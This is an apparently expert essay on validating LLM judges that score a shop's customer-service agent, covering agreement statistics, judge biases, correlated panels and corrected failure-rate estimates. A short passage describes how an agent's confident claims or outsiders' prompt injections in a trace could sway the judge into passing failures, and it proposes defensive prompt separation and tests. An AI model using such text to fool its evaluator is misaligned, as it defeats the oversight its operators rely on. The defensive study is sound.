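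The datasets contained only forced choices from people, so the researchers simulated the human response sets by varying the chance that someone who picked one answer would also have accepted the other. The 30% therefore shows how bad the problem could be under certain assumptions, and a company would have to ask its own labellers to find out how bad it is. That needn't be expensive, since 100 cases labelled both ways were enough to correct most of the error in the simulations.

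The two approaches overlap. Guerdan and colleagues' first recommendation is to write instructions that settle ambiguous cases, or to add a "maybe" option with a clear definition, and a good adjudication meeting produces such instructions. For a compliance claim, I would adjudicate wherever the rubric, or a sensible addition to it, settles the case. Where it doesn't, the label should be "either reading is defensible", and the shop should decide before testing the judge whether that label counts as a failure.

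Whether debatable replies count as failures can decide the result. If 600 random replies include 24 clear failures and 12 debatable ones, the failure rate is 4% without the debatable replies and 6% with them, so the shop meets its 5% limit only if they are excluded. If the file gives only one of these figures, the reader can't see that the result depends on this choice.

### Cost and privacy

Expert time is the main expense. If a reply takes ten minutes to label and staff time costs £30 an hour, two people labelling 2,760 random replies would cost £27,600. The design that uses the script needs about 1,360 replies, including the 200 flagged ones, and would cost £13,600. The shop could save more by having one person label every reply and a second person label a random sample, though it would know less about the quality of the labels on replies labelled only once.

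The judge's verdicts can replace some human labels if the aim is to estimate the failure rate and not to test the judge. In Kim's design the judge scores every case and people label a random subset. If a purely human study would need *n*\* labels, the combined study needs at least

$$n^{*}(1-R^{2}),$$

where *R*² measures how well the judge predicts the human label, from 0 for useless to 1 for perfect. The shop's judge catches 90% of failures, but more than half of its flags are wrong, so its *R*² is only about 0.37. About 315 labels would do the work of 500. *R*² has to come from a pilot study, and an optimistic pilot leads to too small a sample.

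Traces also contain names, addresses and order histories, so labelling exposes customers' data to more people. The shop can replace names, addresses and order numbers with placeholders, but it has to use them consistently. If "order 4471" becomes "order A" in the customer's message, it must also be "order A" in the refund call, or labellers can't tell whether the agent refunded the right order. Amounts and dates usually have to stay. Deleting sensitive sessions outright is more likely to distort the result, because the agent may be failing on those very sessions, such as complaints about injuries or fraud. The shop should count any sessions it leaves out.

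### Keeping tuning cases apart from test cases

Tuning a judge's prompt on a set of cases inflates the judge's score on those cases, just as choosing a detector's threshold on them would inflate the detector's. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a prompt on 100 cases, and each version is really 85% accurate. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 91% by luck alone.

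The shop should therefore divide its cases before anyone works on the judge. The tuning set is for everything that shapes the metric: revising the rubric, writing the prompt, choosing examples to put in it and setting the threshold. The test set is for measuring the final version, and it needs the full 138 failures. All the replies from one session should go in the same set. So should failures with a common cause, such as one outdated policy page, because a prompt tuned on some of them will probably catch the rest.

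A judge may score lower on the test set because of overfitting or because the test traces are harder to label. When Jia and colleagues compared their judges with three human annotators, average agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.73 on the development traces and 0.67 on the test traces. Agreement among the annotators also fell, from 0.70 to 0.67, so harder traces may explain the drop.

The International Network advises evaluators who refine a test in stages to record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. That record also shows whether any test cases have been used for tuning. If the judge does badly and the team reads its mistakes to improve the prompt, those cases have been used for tuning, and the team needs new cases for the next test.

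## Testing the judge against the reference set

The shop now has a frozen judge and a set of labelled replies that nobody used for tuning. It first needs to check how often the judge is right, and then whether the verdict changes with things that shouldn't matter, such as a second run, a different judge model, the layout of a reply or the model that wrote it.

### Agreement, kappa and the two error rates

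The simplest measure is the share of cases where the judge agrees with the human labels, but it is misleading when failures are rare. If 5% of replies contain an unsupported statement, a judge that passes every reply agrees with the labels 95% of the time but catches none of the unsupported statements.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if two raters gave verdicts at random, each at their own usual rate. In the reference set, 95% of replies are labeled as passes, and this judge passes every reply, so $p_e$ = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95. This equals $p_o$, so kappa is zero.

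The shop's own judge caught an estimated 900 of March's 1,000 failures and wrongly flagged 1,100 of the 19,000 good replies:

| | Agreement | Kappa | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A judge that passes everything | 95% | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| The shop's judge | 94% | 0.57 | 90% | 94% |

On raw agreement, the useless judge comes out ahead.

Kappa's own weakness is that it depends on the base rate. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the shop's judge would have a kappa of 0.84 if half the replies were failures and 0.22 if 1% were. A supplier's kappa from a balanced test set therefore isn't comparable with one from live traffic, and a falling kappa may only mean that the agent is failing less often. The file should give sensitivity and specificity first, each with its counts, and put kappa next to them.

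A Microsoft study from January 2026 shows the risk of reporting other measures instead. The researchers generated 600 synthetic conversations, with 3,378 turns, in which an agent used ten map functions to answer questions about places and weather. They varied the agent's instructions to make it excellent, average or bad, and paired it with both clear and vague users. Five OpenAI models from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families acted as judges, and seven human experts applied the same rubrics.

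The experts agreed with one another on 89–93% of pass/fail verdicts, but on only 60–70% of scores from 1 to 5. According to Microsoft, leading judges came close to human agreement on relevance and tool-call accuracy, though the post gives no figures for either. They did worse on intent resolution, which is whether the agent identified and fulfilled what the user wanted. The post compares two versions of that evaluator:

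| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail agreement with people | 66.0% | 75.7% |
| Precision | 61.6% | 90.5% |
| Recall | 83.3% | 62.2% |
| Pass/fail agreement between judge models | 75.6% | 88.9% |

Anyone citing the study should use these rows, because the post's text also compares the 75.6% with the human figures, as if it measured agreement with people.

The post doesn't say whether a "positive" is a success or a failure. The published figures imply that about half the cases were positive, which is enough to work out both possibilities:

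| If "positive" means | Failures caught, version 1 to 2 | Good cases wrongly failed, version 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent succeeded | About 50% to 92% | 17% to 38% |
| The agent failed | 83% to 62% | About 50% to 8% |

For a company that has to show that few failures get through, version 2 is either a large improvement or a step backwards.

### Why published kappas range from 0.48 to 0.90

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 judgments. They warn that raw agreement makes judges look better than they are. On MT-Bench, for example, people compared two answers and chose the better one or declared a tie. They write that a judge with 85% agreement there has a kappa of about 0.48, because chance agreement with three possible labels is about a third.

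The arithmetic doesn't work. With chance agreement of one-third, 85% gives

$$\kappa=\frac{0.85-0.333}{1-0.333}\approx 0.78,$$

and a kappa of 0.48 would need raw agreement of only about 65%.

Ties probably explain the difference. Norman and colleagues exclude the comparisons that people called a tie when they calculate agreement, but they appear to include them in kappa. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which introduced MT-Bench, found that GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time without ties and 66% with them. The 66% figure gives a kappa of 0.49. Judges may rarely declare ties. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 did so for only 4.25% of single-turn queries. Most of the cases that people call a tie then count as disagreements. About half of the 37-point gap between 85% and 0.48 therefore comes from changing which cases count, and the rest from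 correcting for chance. The warning about raw agreement still holds, but a company should calculate both measures on the same cases.

*SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, reports a much better result. Its judge, GPT-5.5, checks the agent's work against a list of specific requirements rather than choosing between answers. Each requirement has explicit conditions for passing, which two experts had refined. The judge matched human judgments on 96% of 941 decisions in each of two runs, with a kappa of about 0.90. The two runs disagreed with each other on 3.3% of decisions, nearly as often as they disagreed with people.

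A judge's score seems to depend heavily on the kind of question it is asked. The judges in Norman and colleagues' study scored between 0.38 and 0.51 on MT-Bench, which records preferences, but the best reached 0.88 on JudgeBench, which records whether answers are correct. An itemised rubric shifts a judge's work towards checking correctness, so I expect it to help the shop too.

The 941 decisions behind the 96% agreement all concern one agent's work on 50 tasks, so they are not 941 independent tests. Li and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole tasks, which gives intervals for kappa from about 0.86 to 0.94. Their agreement figures also count missed failures and false alarms together. If each decision was either pass or fail, the published figures imply that roughly a quarter were failures. In the worst case, where all 34 disagreements in one run were missed failures, the judge's sensitivity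 would be about 85%.

A public ranking can't replace testing the judge on the shop's own replies. Among the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues compared, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from seventeenth to fifth. Some of that movement means little, because the MT-Bench scores are so close that small differences change the order.

### Whether the judge can replace a labeller

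People also disagree with one another, so it is hard to say how much disagreement with the judge is too much. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the judge with the people it would replace. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 cases, and the test then has four steps:

1. Leave out one labeller, say Ann.
2. For each case, compare how well the judge and Ann each match the remaining labellers. The better match wins, and a tie counts as a win for both.
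3. Test whether the judge's win rate is significantly higher than Ann's minus a margin, ε, which allows for the judge being cheaper.
4. Repeat this for every labeller, correcting for the number of tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them, or more where the stakes are high.

A judge that marks every reply as a pass could pass the basic form of this test. Suppose three labellers agree on all 100 replies, five of which are failures. The judge loses to Ann on the five failures and ties on the other 95, so its win rate is 95% against her 100%. With ε at 0.1, that gap is within the margin, and 100 replies are enough to make the result statistically significant against all three labellers. Calderon and colleagues propose a modification for imbalanced labels, which the shop would need.

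Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, avoid the problem by using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two raters. The software repeatedly resamples the cases, draws at least three human labels for each, and replaces one of them with the judge's. It then compares alpha before and after. The judge passes if the software can show, at the 5% significance level, that any drop is smaller than the margin

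$$\varepsilon=0.1\,(1-\alpha_{\text{human}}),$$

which is the default for the panel size used to calibrate it. If the labellers' alpha is 0.70, the mixed panel has to stay above 0.67. In the example with Ann, the judge that passes everything would cut alpha from 1 to about 0.48, with no margin at all, and would fail.

The newer test also works when different people label different cases, as long as each case has at least three labels. The shop has only two per reply, so it would need a third person to label part of the set. When Omar and colleagues tried 18 models as judges on 20 datasets, the judges passed in 35% of 201 judge-dataset pairings. The share rose to 47% with each judge's best prompt, though choosing the best of several prompts on the same data probably inflates this figure.

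About 100 cases were often enough in those experiments, but 100 random replies from the shop would contain only about five failures. Passing means only that the judge is about as good as a typical labeller. That would be a low standard for a question like Im's on policy compliance, where the two labellers had a kappa of about 0.3.

### Repeating the same input

A judge can give a different verdict on the same reply even at temperature 0, the setting that should make a model always choose its most likely next word. Microsoft ran its intent evaluator 100 times on one input with each judge model:

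| Judge | Score of 3 | Score of 4 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4 | 34 | 62 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 48 | 52 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 69 | 17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 90 | 10 |

Two runs of GPT-4.1 on the same response would give different scores 48% of the time. Whether this matters depends on the pass mark. In Microsoft's sample output, the pass mark is 3, so all 500 runs would pass. With a pass mark of 4, GPT-4.1 would fail the response in 40 of 100 runs.

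Repeatedly scoring one input can show that such instability exists, but not how common it is. The shop would learn more by scoring 200 replies three times each than one reply 600 times. It should switch off caching, or the software may return the stored answer instead of scoring the reply again.

A judge's random errors don't cancel out over a month when failures are rare. Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict on a random 3% of replies. In March, it would miss 30 of the 1,000 failures but wrongly flag 570 of the 19,000 good replies, so the reported failure rate would be 7.7% instead of 5%.

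A repeatable judge can still be wrong. Norman and colleagues tested for position bias, a preference for whichever answer comes first or second, by showing each pair of answers in both orders. An unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability of the judges tested (0.992, where 1 is perfect), but it chose the answer in one position in about 69% of its comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 and did so in about 63%.

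These two judges are a reason to doubt Microsoft's suggestion that a small set of human labels is enough when the prompt is unambiguous, the evaluator is stable and different judge models agree. Microsoft found that evaluators with those qualities also matched human judgments better, and illustrates this with the two versions of the intent evaluator. But stability and agreement between models can come from a shared mistake, which only human labels would reveal.

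Norman and colleagues recommend five steps before anyone deploys a judge:

1. Report kappa or Krippendorff's alpha next to raw agreement, and treat it as the main figure.
2. Show each pair of answers in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Repeat the evaluation at least three times at temperature 0, with caching off.
4. Test on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
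5. If repeatability is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

The protocol suits judges that compare two answers. The shop's judge scores one reply at a time, so the second and fifth steps don't apply directly. The shop can still reorder the documents or the permitted verdicts in the prompt and see whether the judge's verdicts change. For a compliance claim, I would add sensitivity and specificity to the first step and replace the fourth with the shop's own reference set.

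### Swapping the judge model

Running a second judge model on the same replies shows how much the result depends on the choice of model. In Microsoft's study, pairs of judge models gave the same pass/fail verdict on intent about 80% of the time on average, and some models were consistently more lenient than others.

Li and colleagues show how much this can change a headline figure. They had Claude Sonnet 5.5 judge the same runs as GPT-5.5. The table gives the share of 50 tasks on which each agent met every requirement for the finished work, when it had written guidance on how to do the task:

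| Agent | GPT-5.5 as judge | Sonnet 5.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52% | 30% |
| GLM-5.2 | 42% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 20% | 8% |

The agents rank in the same order under both judges, and Li and colleagues conclude that their rubrics are robust. That is fair for comparing agents, but a claim such as "at most 5% of responses" is about the rate itself, which here depended heavily on the judge. By human judgment, Opus 4.8 passed 54% of tasks, so GPT-5.5 was close and Sonnet 5.5 was far too strict. The average share of requirements met differed little between the two judges (82% and 78%), but when every requirement must pass, a few extra rejections spread across many tasks can make many of them fail. The shop's rule that one unsupported statement fails the whole reply has the same effect.

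A newer or larger judge is not a safe substitute either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four releases of MiniMax on four datasets. Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring sizes or releases, only two showed a reliable gain, both from the smallest Qwen3 to the next size up. No judge was best on every dataset.

The software that runs the judge can also change the result. In an experiment where two judges debated before giving a verdict, accuracy rose by as much as 32 percentage points. But whenever the software couldn't read a judge's first verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A, and it kept no log of how often this happened. Yang and colleagues therefore don't credit the gain to the debate. The shop should report the number of unreadable verdicts separately, because treating them as passes would lower the reported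 failure rate.

### Changing the form and keeping the substance

The shop's validity test checks whether the verdict changes after a planted error and stays the same after added length or politeness. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes free software from the research organisation RAND that generates both kinds of test. It adds blank lines, spaces or indentation, paraphrases the text, lengthens or shortens it, and writes versions that should get the opposite verdict. For agent transcripts, a model adds or removes a violation, and a person can review the result.

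The researchers tested four judges on 16 agent transcripts with a planted violation and 16 edited to comply with the rubric:

| Judge | Violations missed | Compliant transcripts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

Gemini and Claude have the same overall accuracy, 81%, but Claude's errors are worse for a compliance claim because they hide failures. The sample is too small to rank the judges, though, since missing 5 of 16 violations is compatible with a true miss rate from 11% to 59%. Reviewers also had to edit 14 of the 16 transcripts with planted violations.

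Dev and colleagues also report that layout changes lowered judges' scores more than paraphrasing did, but the evidence is weak. Most of these tests used ten samples per benchmark and counted how often the judge gave the expected answer, so judges also lost points for errors they had already made on the original. On a set of student essays, the judges averaged 38% on exact duplicates and between 35% and 53% after layout changes, so the layout changes are unlikely to explain the low scores.

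The shop should instead compare the judge's verdict on each altered reply with its verdict on the original, then compare the number of changes with the number that occur when the judge rescores unaltered replies. Suppose the judge rescores 200 failures and 4 verdicts change. It then scores longer versions containing the same errors, and 12 verdicts change, 11 of them from fail to pass. If length had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 1 would occur less than 1% of the time, so the judge is probably passing some replies because they are longer.

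Older judges had a serious length bias. In the 2023 MT-Bench paper, padding an answer with a reworded copy of its own list fooled two of three judges on 21 of 23 answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges. But Yang and colleagues added harmless filler to answers and measured a length bias of about 0.13 for the MiniMax models and 0.55 for the smallest Qwen3 model. I would still include a filler test, because it changes only the length of an answer and so tests for the bias more directly than a correlation does.

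For agent traces, *BabelJudge* (2026) starts with a correct trace and damages it, so the right verdict is known in advance. It tests whether a judge prefers longer traces or overlooks a wrong argument or a call to a tool that doesn't exist. The shop could take 50 correct refund traces and make four versions of each: one that refunds £400 instead of £40, one without the policy check, one that calls an invented tool, and one with a harmless extra lookup. The judge should fail the first three versions and pass the last.

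### Favour towards a model's own family

Companies often use one developer's models for both the agent and the judge, and a judge may favour text from its own family. The MT-Bench paper found in 2023 that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own 25% higher, but it had too little data to establish a bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges ranked the same answer. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the effect. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), by contrast, tested three model families and found no significant preference in any of them.

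The main difficulty is that a judge may rate its own family highly because those answers are better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) sums up earlier findings that simple comparisons can mix bias with quality. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, separates the two with a regression on 7,489 pass/fail decisions:

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(\text{fail})=\alpha+\beta\,(\text{same family})+(\text{effect of the answering model})+(\text{effect of the judge}).$$

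The last two terms account for some models failing more often and some judges being stricter. β then measures the effect of the judge and the answering model belonging to the same family. It was negative, which indicates that judges were modestly lenient toward models from their own family.

With human labels, the shop can run a simpler version. It has agents built on models from families A and B answer the same requests, then measures how many of each agent's failures two judges catch:

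| | Failures by agent A caught | Failures by agent B caught |
|---|---|---|
| Judge from family A | 80% | 90% |
| Judge from family B | 88% | 89% |

In these invented figures, judge A catches ten percentage points fewer of agent A's failures than of agent B's. Judge B also does one point worse on agent A, so agent A's failures may be slightly harder to spot. The other nine points suggest that the judges miss more failures by agents from their own family. With about 138 failures in each cell, the 95% margin of error on those nine points is about eleven points either way, so the shop would need a larger sample to be sure.

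If the shop uses only one agent, the sensitivity it measured on that agent's replies already includes the effect of any favouritism the judge shows that agent, unlike a supplier's figure measured on another agent's replies.

### Text in the trace that sways the verdict

The judge reads text written by the agent, and sometimes by outsiders, which may argue for a particular verdict. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, gave judges both an answer and the reasoning behind it. Weak judges often accepted wrong answers that came with fluent reasoning. Strong judges made some use of the reasoning as evidence, but reasoning that looked good could still mislead them.

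A confident claim such as "I have checked the refund policy" could also lead the judge to pass a run whose trace contains no policy check. The shop can score a set of known failures with and without the agent's explanations and count how many change from fail to pass when the explanations are included. If many do, the shop should give the judge only the tool calls and results, plus the final reply if the metric concerns it.

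The judge sees the same customer messages and web pages as the agent, so outsiders can also use prompt injection against the judge. The judge's prompt should clearly separate the trace from the instructions and label the trace as evidence only. This reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, so the test set should include some failures whose traces contain requests for a favourable verdict.

### Why polling doesn't remove shared bias

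Polling can't correct an error that every vote shares, such as misreading the rule on sale items. Suppose a judge always misses 10 of 100 failures for that reason and has a 10% chance of missing each of the other 90, independently in each run. A single run misses 19 failures on average. A majority vote of three runs cuts the random misses from 9 to about 2.5, for a total of about 12.5. More votes can't bring the total below 10.

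A standard formula shows how much a panel's votes are worth when its members make the same mistakes. If *n* judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.56 between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, so these three judges were worth about 1.4. They come from different companies, yet all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Repeated calls to a single model can be even more alike. Yang and colleagues found correlations of 0.66 to 0.97, and on one dataset five votes raised the smallest Qwen3's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

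A unanimous verdict from several judges is also weaker evidence than it looks. Kohli (2026, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) had nine judges from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and found that together they gave about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, their answer differed from the majority of 100 human labels 9% of the time. Some of those cases were debatable, because Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people had disagreed. The whole panel outperformed its best member by at most a fraction of a percentage point.

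The errors of a more varied panel are more independent, but the panel isn't necessarily more accurate. Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier judges with five weaker open models and got the equivalent of 3.8 independent judges. The panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for three frontier judges alone. For the shop, fixing the rubric's rule on sale items would improve accuracy more than adding votes.

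### Setting the pass threshold

A polled judge needs a rule for turning votes into a verdict. Suppose each call catches a given failure 80% of the time and wrongly flags a good reply 5% of the time. If the calls are independent, three votes give:

| Flag the reply if | Failures caught | Good replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any vote says "fail" | 99% | 14% |
| At least two do | 90% | 0.7% |
| All three do | 51% | 0.01% |

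Real votes are correlated, so the rows will differ less in practice. The shop should use its tuning set to choose the rule, weighing missed failures against false alarms as it did for refunds.

The shop also has to decide how good the judge must be before seeing the test results. No single kappa works as the standard because kappa changes with the base rate. Missed failures matter most for the shop's claim, so the first requirement is a minimum sensitivity. Suppose the shop wants to show, with 95% confidence, that the judge catches more than 80% of failures. With 138 failures from a random sample, the judge has to catch at least 119, or 86%. A judge with a true sensitivity of 90% would pass about 94% of the time, while one with exactly 80% would pass about 4% of the time. If the shop drew the sample partly by verdict, it has to apply the reweighting first, and the wider margin of error may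 require a higher score.

Comparing the requirement with the labellers' own performance helps show whether it is realistic. If each labeller alone caught 88% of the failures in the final labels, requiring the judge to catch 95% would probably rule out every judge. The labellers' figure is slightly inflated because their own votes helped decide the final labels.

The shop's requirements might then look like this:

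| Test | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | At least 119 of 138 failures caught |
| Specificity | Above 90%, with 95% confidence |
| Three identical runs on 200 replies | All three verdicts match on at least 190 |
| Rewording, layout and length | At most three percentage points more changes than plain repetition |
| Damaged refund traces | At least 48 of 50 caught for each kind of damage |
| Unreadable verdicts | At most 0.5%, counted as failures |

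These numbers are examples, and a company scoring loan decisions should probably set stricter ones. The shop should also measure sensitivity separately for each type of failure, because a judge can meet the overall requirement and still miss many misstatements of the refund policy. The shop could still use such a judge to check statements about delivery times, but people should check statements about the policy.

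## Correcting the reported rate and stating its uncertainty

A judge that passes all these tests can still produce the wrong failure rate. The shop's judge flagged 10% of March's replies, although only an estimated 5% were failures. Before the shop puts a percentage in its compliance file, it has to correct for the judge's errors and state how uncertain the result is.

### Why a good judge reports the wrong rate

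In Galileo's published test of context adherence, the judge had a sensitivity of 0.892 and a specificity of 0.898. Suppose the shop uses that judge and the same rates hold for its agent. If 50 of every 1,000 replies contain an unsupported statement, the judge flags about 45 of them. It also wrongly flags about 97 of the other 950, so it reports a failure rate of 14.15% when the true rate is 5%.

The judge would flag 10.2% of even a perfect agent's replies, so an agent could meet a target of "95% adherent" on the raw score only by luck in a small sample.

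The raw rate is correct only when missed failures and false alarms are equal in number. For this judge, that happens at a true failure rate of about 49%. The raw rate is too high when the true rate is below that and too low when it is above. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge made 16 errors in one direction and 8 in the other. These partly cancelled, so its reported rate was off by only four percentage points. A nearly correct rate is therefore weak evidence that the individual verdicts are right.

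### The correction formula

Let π be the true failure rate, *s* the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and *p* the share of replies that the judge flags. The flagged replies consist of failures caught and false alarms:

$$p=\pi s+(1-\pi)(1-c).$$

Solving for π gives the corrected rate:

$$\pi=\frac{p+c-1}{s+c-1}.$$

With the published error rates and 14.15% of replies flagged, this is

$$\frac{0.1415+0.898-1}{0.892+0.898-1}=\frac{0.0395}{0.79}=5\%.$$

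Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease was from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges. In the paper's simulations, 95% intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true rate, while intervals around the corrected score contained it about 95% of the time.

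The formula can give a negative rate. If the judge flags 9% of replies, the corrected rate is −1.5%, because the judge would be expected to flag 10.2% of replies even from a perfect agent. Either the 9% is low by chance or the judge's error rates on this agent's replies differ from the ones used in the formula. The shop can report the estimate as 0%, but it still needs to report an upper limit.

### The margin of error

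The corrected rate combines three measured shares, and each has its own sampling error. The shop measures *p* on *n* scored replies, the specificity on *m*_g labelled good replies and the sensitivity on *m*_f labelled failures. A share *x* measured on *k* cases has a variance of *x*(1 − *x*)/*k*. Multiplying each variance by the square of its effect on the corrected rate, then adding the three, gives a 95% margin of

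$$\frac{1.96}{s+c-1}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{(1-\pi)^2c(1-c)}{m_g}+\frac{\pi^2s(1-s)}{m_f}}.$$

Suppose the judge scores one random reply from each of March's 10,000 sessions and flags 14.15% of them. The table shows the margin around the estimate of 5% for several designs:

| Scored replies | Labelled good replies | Labelled failures | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 | 500 | ±3.3 |
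| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | ±7.2 |
| 100,000 | 500 | 500 | ±3.2 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 2,000 | ±3.3 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 500 | ±1.8 |

In the first design, the labelled good replies account for 93% of the variance in the corrected rate, so scoring ten times as many replies or labelling more failures barely reduces it. Most replies are good, so a small error in the specificity affects nearly all of them. An error of one percentage point in the measured specificity shifts the corrected rate by 1.2 points, while the same error in the sensitivity shifts it by only 0.06 points.

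Lee and colleagues therefore recommend labelling a small pilot sample first and using it to decide how to divide the remaining labels. Their rule would split 1,000 labels into about 855 good replies and 145 failures, which cuts the margin from 3.3 to 2.6 points. This split works well for estimating the failure rate, but estimating the sensitivity precisely still requires many failures.

Neither of the first two designs supports the shop's claim of "at most 5%". With 500 labels of each kind, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1.7% to 8.3%, and the corrected estimate would have to be about 2.2% or lower to support the claim with 95% confidence. With 100 of each, even an estimate of 0% has an upper limit of 6.3%.

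The simple margin is also unreliable for small samples, where the interval can extend below zero. Lee and colleagues add a few imaginary successes and failures to each count and shift the interval's centre slightly. The adjusted interval runs from 1.4% to 8.1% for the larger design and from 0% to 11.0% for the smaller one.

Correcting the reported rate can't make it reliable when the judge's error rates are estimated from only a few labels. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity for one catalogue of films came from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The judge in *MemoReason* (2026) matched a person on all 200 calibration cases, but that result is still compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 98.2%. The paper applies this lower limit to sensitivity and specificity separately, but each was estimated from only some of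 the 200 cases, so both limits should be lower.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that labellers' mistakes also carry over into the corrected rate. Suppose people label 1,000 random replies, catch all 50 failures and wrongly fail 2% of the 950 good ones. They then record 69 failures, and the judge's measured sensitivity drops from 89% to about 67%, although the judge hasn't changed. The corrected rate becomes 6.9% instead of the true 5%, because it estimates how often people would fail a reply under their own reading of the rubric.

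### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating the sensitivity and specificity. People label a random sample of the same month's replies, which the judge also scores. The shop then takes the judge's flagged share across all the other scored replies and subtracts the amount by which the judge overcounted in the labelled sample:

$$\hat\pi=\hat p-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\text{judge}_j-\text{human}_j).$$

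Suppose the judge flags 14.15% of 10,000 replies as failures. In another 1,000 random replies, people find 50 failures and the judge flags 142. The judge overcounted by 92 failures in this sample, or 9.2 percentage points, so the estimated failure rate is 14.15 − 9.2 = 4.95%.

This gives the judge's average full weight, even if the judge is poor. A tuned version, called PPI++, starts from the human result and moves it only part of the way:

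$$\hat\pi=\bar h+\lambda(\hat p-\hat p_{\text{lab}}).$$

Here $\bar h$ is the share of the labelled sample that people marked as failures, and $\hat p_{\text{lab}}$ is the share that the judge flagged. If the judge flags a larger share of the labelled sample than it does elsewhere, the sample probably contains too many failures, so the formula lowers the estimate. Setting λ to 1 gives the plain version of the formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. In this case, a λ of about 0.28 minimises the variance.

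Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance of each method. Their formulas give these margins for the shop's 10,000 scored replies and 1,000 random labels, with a true failure rate of 5%:

| Method | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Correction formula | ±2.5 |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | ±2.0 |
| Human labels alone | ±1.4 |
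| Tuned prediction-powered inference | ±1.2 |

Using the human labels alone works better than two of the three methods that also use the judge. The correction formula works worst because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores that people found 50 failures in 1,000 replies. The tuned method improves on human labels alone, but only as much as about 285 extra labels would. It would support the shop's claim if its estimate were about 4% or lower.

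The judge adds little partly because failures are rare. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction formula beats human labels alone, assuming an unlimited supply of scored replies. With the published error rates, it does so only if the true failure rate is between about 18% and 81%. They also tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough for the formula to beat human labels at any failure rate. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

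Chen and colleagues also tried the methods on real preference data, with 10% of the comparisons labelled. Their 90% intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide with the correction formula, 35 to 44 with plain prediction-powered inference and 27 to 30 with the tuned version. The usual formula for a proportion, applied to those 41 to 49 labels alone, would have given intervals about 24 to 26 points wide, so the judges may have added nothing. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared prediction-powered estimates with estimates from human labels alone. The prediction-powered estimates typically varied just as much, and their intervals were wider at every labelling budget.

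*Noisy but Valid* (2026) studies how to test a failure rate against a fixed limit, which the shop must do to support its claim. Using a judge with estimated error rates worked better than using human labels alone only in some conditions, typically when the judge was accurate. Prediction-powered methods usually did better.

### Which method to use

For a monthly compliance claim, the tuned method is the best choice if people can label a random sample of that month's replies. Human labels alone are nearly as good when failures are rare, and they are easier to explain to an auditor. If some replies are more likely to be sampled than others, either estimate needs weights. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most prediction-powered methods assume a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier results, so the shop shouldn't use the labels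 so far to decide which replies to sample next.

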